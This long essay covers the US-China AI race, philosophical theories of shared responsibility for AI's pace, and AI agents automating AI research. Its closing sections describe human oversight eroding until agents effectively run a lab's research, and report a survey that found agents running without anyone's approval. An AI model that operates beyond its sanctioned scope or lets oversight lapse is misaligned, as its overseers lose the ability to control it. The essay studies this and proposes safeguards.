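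The size of the current gap is uncertain too. Epoch dates models by public release, but American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead. Other measures mostly put the gap at around half a year. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* cites a joint American and British government assessment that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, was about six months behind in cyber capabilities. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the state-affiliated newspaper Global Times, cites a gap that looks much narrower, a 2.7 per cent difference in overall performance from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The figures may be compatible, since two models can have nearly the same score even if one came out half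 a year after the other.

The gap between American and Chinese models may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports estimates of up to nine months, because of tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning has cut what distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but expects them to find workarounds. Chinese developers can also still learn from American programming agents, because customers can see the steps a model takes while writing code and can test the result. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says that rented foreign computing and smuggled chips supply more than two fifths of China's AI compute, and that Tencent has admitted its training will slow.

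If American developers halved their speed and Chinese developers kept theirs, the American lead of six and a half months would last about 13 months. But Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from, and if that slowed them by a quarter, the lead would last about 26 months. These sums only show how much the result depends on Chinese developers learning from American models. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or on automated research to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before release might widen the gap, because they would slow Chinese developers without slowing research inside American companies.

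Estimates like these seldom settle the political argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that democracies could slow down only by as much as they lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. When Chinese models are behind, officials point to China's electricity, engineers or data instead. She argues that none of these matters much over the length of a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but lacks the chips to use it for AI. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

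Some of those who warn about China profit from the warning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have invoked Chinese competition since 2018 to resist regulation and win military contracts. Their motive doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to ask how much each rule would burden companies, since "slowing down" can mean anything from publishing a safety plan to a halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in 2025 that the American lead rests on compute, and that the disclosures and tests then under discussion would cost too little to threaten it.

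### Does racing make rivals race?

People who make this prediction treat the rival's speed as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, as part of a wider argument that racing is in no country's interest. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. Supporters of a race expect the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else.

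Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a narrow lead would let a country dominate its rivals. A lead of one generation might not be enough, and the loser could steal the winner's model weights or sabotage its data centres. They also expect racing to leave less time for safety. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs better models to study, and that those models will help do the research. This is a fair objection to stopping permanently, but a weaker defence of a country that refuses to slow down when its tests find a danger, because tests are of little use if their results cannot change what anyone does.

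In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, a country gets a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. They lower the payoff for racing together to 1, because of the risks, and for racing alone to 3, because dominance is uncertain. They conclude that racing no longer dominates, but it still weakly dominates. If the rival holds back, both choices give 3, and if the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. On these numbers, a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race.

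Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's choice to race or hold back affects its rival's. If one country races, they say, it persuades the other that the winner will dominate and that restraint is hopeless. In 2025 they saw little sign that China was racing to AGI, partly because American and Chinese labs still published many of their best models. 80,000 Hours reports that most Chinese developers still do. A government seeking a secret lead would be unlikely to encourage that.

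A large lead can also frighten the country that lacks it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. China also has reason to doubt American offers of restraint, since Amodei wants pacing together with tighter controls on chips for China. The experts quoted in Global Times see the whole proposal as a way to contain China, and one of them, Ma Jihua, says, "No company will actually slow down." The outlet has an interest in saying so, but the suspicion is reasonable. In the trust dilemma, A has to convince B that it is pacing, which is hard to do while A is trying to lengthen its lead.

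If the United States slowed down, rivals might not go on just as fast, because they respond partly to what they see others doing. This doesn't show that China would slow down too. Chinese companies compete with each other and want better products whatever Washington does.

### Whether continuing is wrong

Suppose a rival would do exactly what a developer declines to do. Glover (1975), a British moral philosopher, examined the defence "if I don't do it, someone else will" in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He treated it as one of several arguments that a single act doesn't count. He thought most people would not take it very seriously, but found it hard to answer if acts matter only for their consequences, since those would be the same either way.

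Some of these arguments rely on an act being small. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating, each with a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one person's lunch, each has plainly done harm. If each takes one bean from every plate, nobody can notice what any one bandit has done, but the villagers go just as hungry. Under Glover's Principle of Divisibility, when harm is a matter of degree, someone who contributes a hundredth of it has done a hundredth of the harm, even if nobody can perceive that part. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) stress his distinction between these cases and those with an absolute threshold, such as an election, where a vote that falls short of the number needed to win, or exceeds it, doesn't change who wins.

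By this principle, a developer that raises the frontier by one point in a year when it rises by 14 has caused a fourteenth of the rise. But the principle is a better reply to "my part is too small" than to "someone else would have done my part", because a bean that another bandit would have taken is gone either way.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by too little to notice. Together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He applied the same reasoning to two people who shoot the same man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference by itself, but together the two people kill him, and they are the smallest group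 who could have saved him by all acting differently.

In the Harrow case, suppose the rival's model came out a week later and could write the same attacks on water plants. Harrow's chief executive could truthfully say that waiting would not have protected the town, and her rival could say the same. On Parfit's view, neither has an excuse, because the town would have been safe if both had waited.

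Parfit's reply works less well if the second company never acts. A murderer is not excused because another assassin was waiting to kill the same victim, but it is odd to say that the two of them killed the victim together. The reply also assumes that the group does harm, so someone who thinks that the leading developers together do far more good than harm can accept it and keep developing AI.

Another objection concerns fairness rather than effects. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) points out that Glover assumes an act matters only if it makes a difference to others, but someone may think it unfair to take part in a practice even if others would have done so anyway. Most people accept something like this about bribery. An official who takes a bribe has done wrong even if a colleague would otherwise have taken it.

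A rival is also rarely certain to take a developer's place. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival would release an equally dangerous model at the same time, a tenth of the expected harm still depends on the developer's choice, which is a lot when the possible harm is very large.

### What joining a race adds

Competitors in a race influence one another's behavior, unlike Glover's bandits and Parfit's torturers. A developer that launches early gives its rivals a reason to hurry, shows investors that hurrying is profitable, and gives other companies a better model to copy. In such cases, the excuse "it makes no difference" is often false as well as insufficient.

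If ChinaTalk is roughly right, Chinese models have arrived half a year or more earlier because of American work. American developers who cite close Chinese competition as their reason to go fast have therefore helped to make it close. They did not intend this, and some have tried hard to prevent copying, but they cannot assume that Chinese progress would have come as soon without them.

Glover thought that people who resist pressure make it easier for others to resist, and this effect can be larger than the direct effect of refusing. But a company that stops can't count on this, since a rival may take its customers.

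The excuse is strongest for someone who would stop if the others did. A developer that says only competition keeps it going can show this by supporting rules that would bind it along with its rivals, as Amodei and Altman both did in September. A company or government that would go on even if every rival agreed to stop has another reason, such as profit, prestige or the hope of curing diseases. That reason may be good, but they still have to defend it on its merits. The same is true of officials who would never consider a lead over China large enough.

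### Anthropic's "Race to the Top"

Anthropic claims that its work changes the outcome for the better, because a careful company at the frontier improves the behaviour of the rest. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, it will go to someone who would do it more enthusiastically. Strict consequentialism seems to imply that George should accept. Williams thought this ignored how much it matters that George himself would be doing the work.

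In his November essay, Amodei says that in the "Race to the Top," Anthropic should show that careful practices are possible and let the market spread them, not try to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He thinks pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

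Some evidence suggests that AI companies imitate each other's safety measures. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman soon promised the same. But public pressure and expected regulation also encouraged these steps, so nobody can say how much was due to Anthropic. Companies have also imitated each other in loosening their rules, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did in 2025 and 2026.

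Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. Leading gives Anthropic more power to raise other companies' standards, but it also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to improve safety, and so encourages rivals both to race and to improve safety. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, the best safety practices are still far from good enough. He also worries that job candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits value.

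Whether the exchange is good depends on how much sooner dangerous capabilities arrive because Anthropic competes, and how much safer the industry is when they do. Nobody has measured either. Amodei can cite the research and rules that others have adopted, while his critics can cite Claude's success as a programming tool, which other developers have worked hard to match. This evidence doesn't settle the question, and Anthropic has an obvious financial interest in concluding that the exchange is good.

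Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works from behind, though less powerfully, which weakens it as an argument for being first. A company could stay a few months behind the frontier, publish its safety research and hire on its reputation, while adding less to the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's remaining reasons to lead are mostly commercial and geopolitical. It needs revenue to pay for its research, and it argues in a policy paper on 2028 that democracies should build a "commanding lead" over China to avoid a destabilising contest between near equals. But an American company can serve that aim without being ahead of other American companies.

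## How responsibility is divided among many contributors

A company that stays a few months behind the frontier still adds to the pace of AI, as do its staff, its funders, the governments that encourage it and the customers who pay it. With so many contributors, it is hard to say how much responsibility each one bears.

### The problem of many hands

This difficulty is usually called the problem of many hands, a name that comes from *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) by the American political theorist Dennis Thompson. Thompson observed that because many officials contribute to a government's policies in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. He thought the usual responses to this problem distort the idea of responsibility.

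When many people contribute to an outcome, a hierarchical approach blames whoever has the most authority, but leaders have imperfect control over their subordinates. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on Thompson's article, politicians readily accept full responsibility because it cuts the inquiry short. A collective approach blames everyone in the organisation equally, or only the organisation itself, so it treats an official who protested the same as the one who ignored her.

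Thompson preferred personal responsibility, which applies the usual tests of contribution, knowledge and control to each official. An official can be responsible for an outcome without being its main cause or bearing full responsibility for it.

Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that "I didn't know" is no excuse if an official should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she could not foresee the particular one. His example is a strong incentive to finish a job fast, which makes people more likely to neglect safety. By this standard, the fund that gave Harrow a June deadline can't fully excuse itself by saying that nobody had mentioned water plants.

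Officials who say they had no choice usually mean only that they disliked their options. Before the financial crisis, investment banks pressed rating agencies to give high ratings to bundles of risky mortgages, and this business brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. The agencies could still have lowered the ratings, as they eventually did. AI developers who cite competition describe a similar pressure.

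Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It is hard to name anyone who caused the environmental harm from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but particular managers at BP approved pipes that were riskier than the company's own standards allowed. Similarly, far fewer people are responsible for Harrow's decision to release a model on 28 June, after an evaluator had warned about it, than for the overall pace of AI.

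Even so, he accepts that the individual mistakes in a great disaster may seem small beside the damage. He proposes assigning particular people to watch over an organisation's structure and correct its defects. If they neglect this, everyone will know whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many others contributed to it.

### How much depends on each party

Thompson's causal test shows only whether someone contributed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure how much the outcome depended on each contributor. For anyone who was a cause of the outcome,

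degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. Anyone who was not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of his six voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If he wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

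Suppose five developers are racing and one is enough to keep the pace fast. The pace depends on any one of them only if the other four stop, so k is 4 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/5. If two stop, the remaining three have a degree of 1/3 each. If only one is still racing, its degree is 1. Developers that have stopped have a degree of 0.

A developer that excuses itself by pointing to its rivals is relying on a low degree of responsibility that will rise as those rivals drop out. Chockler and Halpern also use this measure to test how well a computer system tolerates faults, because a part with a low degree has many substitutes. Similarly, a race in which each developer's degree is 1/5 would continue if any four of them dropped out. Small degrees of responsibility mean the race is hard to stop, so they are not a good reason to worry about it less.

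The measure fits some of the judgments people make. The 2017 survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which teams counted triangles and participants divided the responsibility for the result. The measure predicted their judgments better than a simple test of whether each player had made the difference or a rule based on how far off each player's count was. But the players all had the same role, unlike engineers and chief executives.

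A contributor's degree of responsibility can depend on which alternatives count as possible. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy did not break the bottle, so his degree is 0. Suzy's is 1/2, because the bottle would have survived only if Billy had also held back. But if Billy throwing and missing counts as possible, Suzy's degree is 1. If Harrow releases a dangerous model a week before its rival would have, Harrow is in Suzy's position. People may disagree about how much its decision mattered because they disagree about whether the rival could have failed or changed its mind.

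Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. In a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle is loaded, and nobody knows whose, each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10, though only one of them killed the prisoner. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that all four rivals will race whatever she does, and a 20 per cent chance that all four will stop. Her degree of blame for racing is

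0.8 × 1/5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36.

If she convinces herself that her rivals will certainly continue, her degree of blame falls to 0.2. So she could reduce her blame by being too pessimistic about them, unless we judge her by what she ought to have believed. Chockler and Halpern allow blame to be judged this way. A doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous has no blame relative to his actual beliefs, but a great deal relative to what he ought to have believed if the danger was well documented.

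Their "blame" is still not moral blame, because it deliberately leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. They consider President Truman partly responsible and to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done.

### When each developer adds to the pace

Now suppose that one developer cannot set the pace alone, and each developer's work adds to it. In the invented example below, five developers together raise the frontier by 14 points a year.

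| Developer | Points it adds | Share of the total | Degree, if one racer is enough | Degree for a pace of at least 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 36% | 1/5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 29% | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| C | 2 | 14% | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| D | 2 | 14% | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| E | 1 | 7% | 1/5 | 1/2 |

Every developer can now slow the pace by stopping. If E stops, the pace is 1 point lower whatever the others do, falling from 14 points to 13 if they all continue. If A stops, B's share of the total rises from 29 to 44 per cent, but B still adds 4 points, so its conduct is no worse than before.

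Chockler and Halpern's measure applies to outcomes that either happen or do not, such as a pace of at least 10 points. A can prevent this by stopping alone. Each of the others can prevent it only if one more developer also stops, so B and E have the same degree of responsibility, although B adds four times as much to the pace. The degrees measure how near each party is to deciding the outcome, while the shares measure how much each adds. A regulator deciding whom to persuade first would find the degrees more useful, but the shares would be a fairer way to divide up a bill.

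The real frontier is probably closer to the one-racer case over a few months, since rivals are so close behind. Over several years it is closer to a sum, because developers learn from one another.

### Can a company or an industry be blamed?

A company can make a decision that most of its directors oppose. Suppose Harrow's rules allow a release if the tests covered the serious risks and the model passed them. One of its three directors thinks both conditions hold, another thinks the tests covered the serious risks but the model failed them, and the third thinks the model passed but the tests missed serious risks. If the board votes on each condition separately, each is approved two to one and Harrow releases the model, although two directors think it should not.

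Cases like this persuade some philosophers that a company can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, trace this "problem of no hands" to Philip Pettit, but think this conclusion is too hasty. In the Harrow example, the directors had accepted the voting procedure and could have asked for a final vote on the release itself. They share responsibility for the bad procedure even if they don't hold the belief it produced.

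Thompson doubts it matters much whether a company is a moral agent in the way a person is, since courts can fine it and the public can condemn it either way. He objects only when the company alone is blamed. When a company is punished, its members suffer whether or not they did anything wrong. After a jury convicted the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing the investigation of Enron, the firm collapsed, though most of its 28,000 American employees had never worked on Enron's accounts. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* treats such unfairness to members who did no harm as a central difficulty.

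An industry is harder to blame than a company because it usually has no procedure for making decisions. The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly, but so far each still decides for itself what to train. But an industry can share liability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of groups whose members all answer for the faults of a few, usually because they have strong interests in common. American nuclear operators, for example, must all contribute by law if an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers. This gives them a financial reason to care how carefully the others run their reactors, and AI developers mostly lack such a reason.

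### Complicity

A person can also be responsible for taking part in what others do. In his book *Complicity* (2000), the American legal philosopher Christopher Kutz discussed the 1945 bombing of Dresden. So many aircraft took part that hardly any individual airman affected how much of the city burned. Kutz argued that each was still accountable for the destruction, because each intentionally did his part in a joint act. On this view, a researcher can be accountable for a model that his company would have finished without him. If he resigns, as Coxon did, he stops taking part, even if the company hardly slows down.

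Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argued in 2013 that a helper's complicity grows with the seriousness of the wrong, the size of the helper's contribution, and how knowingly and freely the helper acted, and that sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes it worse. Courts consider similar factors. In 2023 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub by letting the group use their ordinary services. A cloud company that rents computers to anyone on the same terms could defend itself in a similar way, but one that builds a data centre for a single developer's training runs has a weaker defence.

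All of this assumes that the act people contribute to is wrong, so someone who thinks faster AI does more good than harm will consider contributors complicit only in particular reckless releases.

### Young's social connection model

Many contributors to AI's pace break no rule and intend no harm. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her theory of responsibility for cases like this. Her main example, in a 2006 article, was the clothing trade, in which shoppers, brands and factory owners together keep workers in sweatshops. She held that everyone who contributes to a process with unjust results, guilty or not, has a responsibility to help change it. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) explains that shoppers share a political responsibility even though they do nothing morally wrong by buying clothes.

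Her model differs from ordinary blame, which picks out a few culprits and thereby clears everyone else. Under her model, people also question background conditions that they take for granted when assigning blame, such as the rules of competition, and ask what they should do next. People share the responsibility and can meet it only by acting together.

Young gave four grounds for deciding who should do what. People with power over the process should use it. People who enjoy privilege because of the process can usually give something up without much hardship. People with an interest in change, including those the process harms, have a reason to press for it. Groups such as unions and shareholder associations have collective ability because they already have ways of acting together.

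These grounds are disputed. Political scientist Mara Marin agrees that people in different positions have different responsibilities, but denies that privilege or unequal power explains why. She argues that people have these responsibilities because unjust structures make them who they are, which also gives them the power to change those structures. Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, accepts that structural injustice needs a new idea of responsibility but rejects several assumptions behind Young's contrast between her model and liability. Critics also complain that Young never defined "connection". Almost everyone has some connection to AI, so the word does little to narrow down who is responsible.

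Her model applies only where there is an injustice, just as complicity requires a wrong. The risks of AI may be an injustice if some people profit while others bear dangers they could not refuse, but the speed of progress alone would not be one.

### Five people and one release

Suppose Harrow builds a second model, and its chief executive launches it despite another alarming test. She needs the support of at least 30 of her 40 pretraining engineers, 500 of her 1,000 investors, who hold equal stakes, and 5 million of her 10 million subscribers. Every engineer, investor and subscriber supports her. A minister who knows about the test could forbid the launch but does nothing. The table applies the main theories to her, to the minister and to one member of each group. The numbers are invented.

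| Who | Could they have done otherwise? | Degree of responsibility | Complicity | Main grounds for a duty, on Young's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | Yes, at a cost to his career | 1/11 | Considerable, if he knew of the test and carried on | Collective ability, with colleagues |
| Chief executive | Yes, she could wait | 1 | She is the main actor | Power and privilege |
| Pension fund | Yes, it could ask about tests or refuse to invest | 1/501 | Slight, unless it knew and pressed for the launch | Privilege, and collective ability with other funds |
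| Minister | Yes, he had the authority | 1 | Depends on whether he wanted the launch | Power |
| User | Yes, but with almost no effect | About 1 in 5 million | Hardly any | Interest, and collective ability through a consumer group |

The theories agree about the chief executive's responsibility and disagree most about the researcher's. His degree of responsibility is low because Harrow has ten more engineers than it needs. Kutz would give this little weight, since the researcher knowingly does his part. Young would ask what he could do with his colleagues, and eleven engineers could stop the model by refusing together. But Harrow might replace them, and the first to refuse could lose his job without stopping the model.

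The minister did nothing, yet he has the same degree of responsibility as the chief executive. His failure to act counts against him because he knew about the test and had the power to act. Few real ministers have that power, and those who lack it can at most be responsible for not seeking it.

The pension fund's influence depends almost entirely on other investors. Climate Action 100+, a coalition founded in 2017, grew to hundreds of investors who pressed large polluters to cut emissions. In 2024, several of the biggest American asset managers left or reduced their involvement under pressure from Republican politicians. A coalition on AI might meet similar opposition. The fund's managers may also need to show that a reckless developer is a bad investment, because they have a duty to savers.

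Holding a group responsible spreads the consequences more widely. A fine on Harrow would reduce the value of the researcher's shares even if he had objected, and cost the fund's savers money. If the state had to compensate victims because of the minister's failure, taxpayers would pay. The users don't belong to any organisation that a court could fine.

### Shares that add up to too little or too much

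The degrees of responsibility of everyone who went along with Harrow's launch, together with those of the chief executive and the minister, add up to more than nine. The 40 engineers alone account for 3.6, over three times as much as the chief executive. These totals are not absurd, because the degrees are not shares of a fixed amount of responsibility. Two people who plan and commit a murder together are each fully guilty of it, and neither becomes less guilty if a third joins in. Likewise, the chief executive does not become less responsible by hiring another engineer.

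Dividing compensation is a real problem because the shares have to add up to the victim's full loss. In 1980 the California Supreme Court considered the case of women who had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, but who could not tell which company had made the pills. The court allowed them to claim from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. In 1988 it added that no company had to cover another's share, so victims could not recover the part owed by manufacturers that were bankrupt or missing from the case. If several developers' models contribute to one disaster, courts may face a similar choice between making each company pay only its share, which leaves victims short, and making one solvent company pay for all of them.

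### Blame and cooperation

Investigators need people to admit what they did, and people admit less when they expect punishment. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided singling out individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson recognises the political problem but thinks the choice weakened the report. The report said that information "was not shared" but did not identify who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which offices to redesign. He argues that reformers must know who made which decision, though they need not always publish the names.

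Other fields protect people who report their own mistakes. American pilots who promptly report unintended mistakes through a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want named people to be responsible for important AI decisions, also warn that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge a decision by what the person making it knew and did, whatever the outcome. This approach suits AI well because developers can often choose whether to disclose an incident. Protection for reporting an accident need not extend to someone who ignored a warning.

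### When responsibility spreads too widely

Spreading responsibility widely can help the powerful. In 2004 BP, then one of the largest oil companies, offered the public a calculator for working out their own carbon footprints. The calculator may have been accurate, but it drew attention away from the company's product and toward its customers' habits. A developer that says everyone is responsible for AI's direction could likewise draw attention away from its own role. Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible, nobody is likely to act. The minority on the American commission on the financial crisis objected that "when everything is important, nothing is," because the majority report blamed so many people and institutions.

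Young's four grounds partly answer this, since they give the most demanding duties to those with the most power. The model is weaker when a powerful person ignores those duties. Young thought others could criticise such people but should not blame them, because blame makes people defensive and divides those who need to cooperate. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that this lets people off too easily. If a minister has a duty to seek rules for AI this year and does nothing, next year people can rightly blame him for neglecting it.

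## Who is responsible when AI systems do the research

AI agents now do a growing part of the work of making better AI. Voters can blame a minister who neglects his duty, and a court can fine a company, but neither remedy would work on an agent. If agents did nearly all of this work, some people would conclude that nobody was responsible for the pace of AI progress any more.

### How much of the research AI does

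Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, "leads". According to Tech Trenches, the figure rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI says its agents finish 46 per cent of short research tasks unaided. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI hopes to have a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. The two percentages aren't meaningfully comparable, because one depends on who led the work and the other on whether an agent completed it.

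Code is easier to count. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the average code output of the company's engineers at eight times the 2021–2025 level. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modelled what such a rise means for research as a whole. All his models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

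Staff give much higher estimates. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had said a few months earlier. METR called these polls very weak evidence. In a survey of AI users in May, METR (2026) had given one reason why such estimates run high, which is that people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Another is that AI speeds up only part of the job:

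overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share goes. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes about twice as fast, which is close to METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the job would go only 2.2 times as fast. A much larger gain would require AI to take over the rest, such as choosing what to try and judging the results.

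METR also acknowledged weaknesses in its own estimate, according to Infobae. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also said that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year's growth look faster by comparison. If METR is right that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Tech Trenches, whose author uses Claude for programming, found some of the year's new versions worse than the ones they replaced. That is compatible with METR's finding, since his work is less tidy than benchmark tasks.

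### From assistance to recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, in its full form with no human involved. Parekh divides progress toward this into three stages. In the first, people design the experiments, write the code and grade the results with some help from AI. In the second, AI does most of this while people supervise. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor. He places the industry in the second stage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent.

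The middle stage can speed progress up without starting a runaway. A better model helps researchers find the next improvement sooner, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Suppose each generation makes research r times as fast, and its successor takes d times as much research. Then

length of the next cycle = length of this cycle × d / r.

If d is 1.5 and r is 1.2, a six-month cycle is followed by one of seven and a half months, so progress slows down even though AI is helping. If r is 2, the next two cycles take 4.5 and 3.4 months, and in theory an endless series of generations would fit into two years. Training takes time on physical chips, so the cycles could not shrink forever. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects the available compute to determine the pace almost entirely in the full form, leaving people with oversight and verification.

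Nobody has measured r or d well enough to know which case applies. METR found that progress has been faster since October 2025, but if the process were self-sustaining, the rate would keep rising. There are hints that it has kept rising. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration then went from at least 1.5 times in September to about 1.7, and METR's reached 1.9 after it added unreleased models. But these autumn figures all lie within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the rise may be noise.

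METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Forecasts differ widely. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who extended Anthropic's index forward and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That is a long extrapolation from a trend measured mostly between February and August. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology dismissed the companies' talk of self-improvement as a "hype train" in a post that Scientific American reported in June.

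### Where a person still decides

In the middle stage, people still set the goal, the compute and the standing instructions, and decide which results to accept. Suppose Harrow's head of research asks a group of agents to find a cheaper way to train programming models. She gives them 2,000 chips for a week and lets them start any experiment below a certain cost without asking. The agents design, run and rank 300 experiments. She then picks two results to use in the next training run.

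Each of these decisions can shrink without anyone noticing. The goal becomes "improve the model". Access to the chips renews automatically every week, and nobody cancels the instruction about cost when experiments get cheaper and more numerous. By spring she reads only the agents' summary and approves whatever they ranked first, so AI is running Harrow's research even though she never decided to let it.

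People also decide whether the acceleration has gone far enough to trigger a company's own rules. Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The decision is up to Amodei and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and he promised the company's own assessment within weeks.

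### The argument from delegation

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give control to AI, one delegation at a time, rather than AI taking it from them. An agent can do research only because someone gave it a goal, chips and permission, and that person could have given it less or taken some of it back. People who delegate a task remain responsible for it, just as a surgeon who lets a trainee operate remains responsible for the patient.

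Standing instructions are the weak point, because an agent stores the instruction but not its purpose, and keeps following it after the person who wrote it has changed jobs. In a 2026 survey for a company that sells control tools, 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the survey rough. They would give every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and a date on which the agent stops unless someone renews it. A separate system would log what the agent did. The proposal is modelled on a power of attorney, a written authority to act for another person within limits until that person withdraws it.

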